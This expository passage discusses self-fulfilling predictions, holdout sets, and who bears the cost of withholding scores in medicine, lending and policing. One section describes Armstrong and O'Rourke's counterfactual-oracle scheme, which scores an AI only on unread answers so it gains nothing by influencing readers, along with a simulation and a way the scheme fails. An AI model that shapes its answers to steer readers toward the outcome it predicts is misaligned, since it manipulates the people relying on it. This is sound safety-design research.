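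There is a way around the theorem in some cases. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a system in which people report their beliefs at the same time, so none of them sees the others' reports or knows which decision will result. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty can replace deliberate randomness. Decision-makers can also ask experts to recommend an action instead of forecasting the results of each one, an approach Chen and colleagues examine in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

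A related idea removes the reward for influence by scoring a forecast only when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an AI system that only answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, an automatic scorer grades the system's answer and no person ever sees it. The rest of the time, people read the answer but it isn't scored. The system can't improve its score by influencing readers, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains a version that uses a coin toss.

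The scheme is easy to spoil. If people ask a second system the same question when the first system's answer is withheld, the first system may predict what will happen after they read the second system's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated the scheme with 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The system learned to predict profits perfectly when nobody saw its forecasts, but its forecasts stayed wrong when people saw them. For example, it forecast 6 for a company that would have made 6 if nobody had seen the forecast, and the company made 7.8 when people saw it. A published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to come true.

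*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world, since anyone reading it knows the assumption is false. This objection is good if the reader wants to know how much the company will actually make, but weaker if she is deciding whether to act, as readers of the 2014 Ebola forecast were.

### Who bears the cost

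People who go without a prediction usually don't benefit from what is learned by withholding it. Women in the holdout set get no pre-eclampsia score so that women in the next round can get a more accurate one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it may be unethical *not* to have a holdout, because otherwise everybody gets a less accurate score. This argument is about the total benefit to all women, and it offers little to a woman who becomes ill because nobody calculated her score. Choosing the holdout set by lot at least gives everyone the same chance of missing out, provided the same hospital doesn't go without every time.

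They accept that if it is intolerable for even one person to go without a score, there can be no holdout, and everyone has to live with less accurate predictions. Withholding scores is easier to defend where ordinary care already works well and mistakes do little damage, as with tooth decay.

But this assumes that acting on the prediction helps, and often nobody knows whether it does. In a trial of the radiotherapy model, the patients whose doctors didn't get it would be better off. It is best to randomise early, because after several years of predictions that came true, doctors may feel it would be wrong to withhold them from anyone, even if the predictions came true only because doctors acted on them.

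In many harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, the action taken on the prediction burdens the person it is about. A flagged borrower who is charged the ordinary interest rate gains from the experiment, and the lender loses some income. That seems fair, since the lender profits from its predictions and will use what it learns. Police patrols are a less clear case, because residents of streets without extra patrols may have fewer encounters with the police but more burglaries. Those residents should probably have a say in whether the police run the experiment.

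Hans's case is the hardest because good care can require withdrawing life support, and doctors then can't see what would have happened if it had continued. They can't reasonably keep randomly chosen patients on life support against their interests. They can only follow patients who stayed on it for other reasons, such as a family's faith or a country's laws, and try to work out how similar those patients are to Hans.
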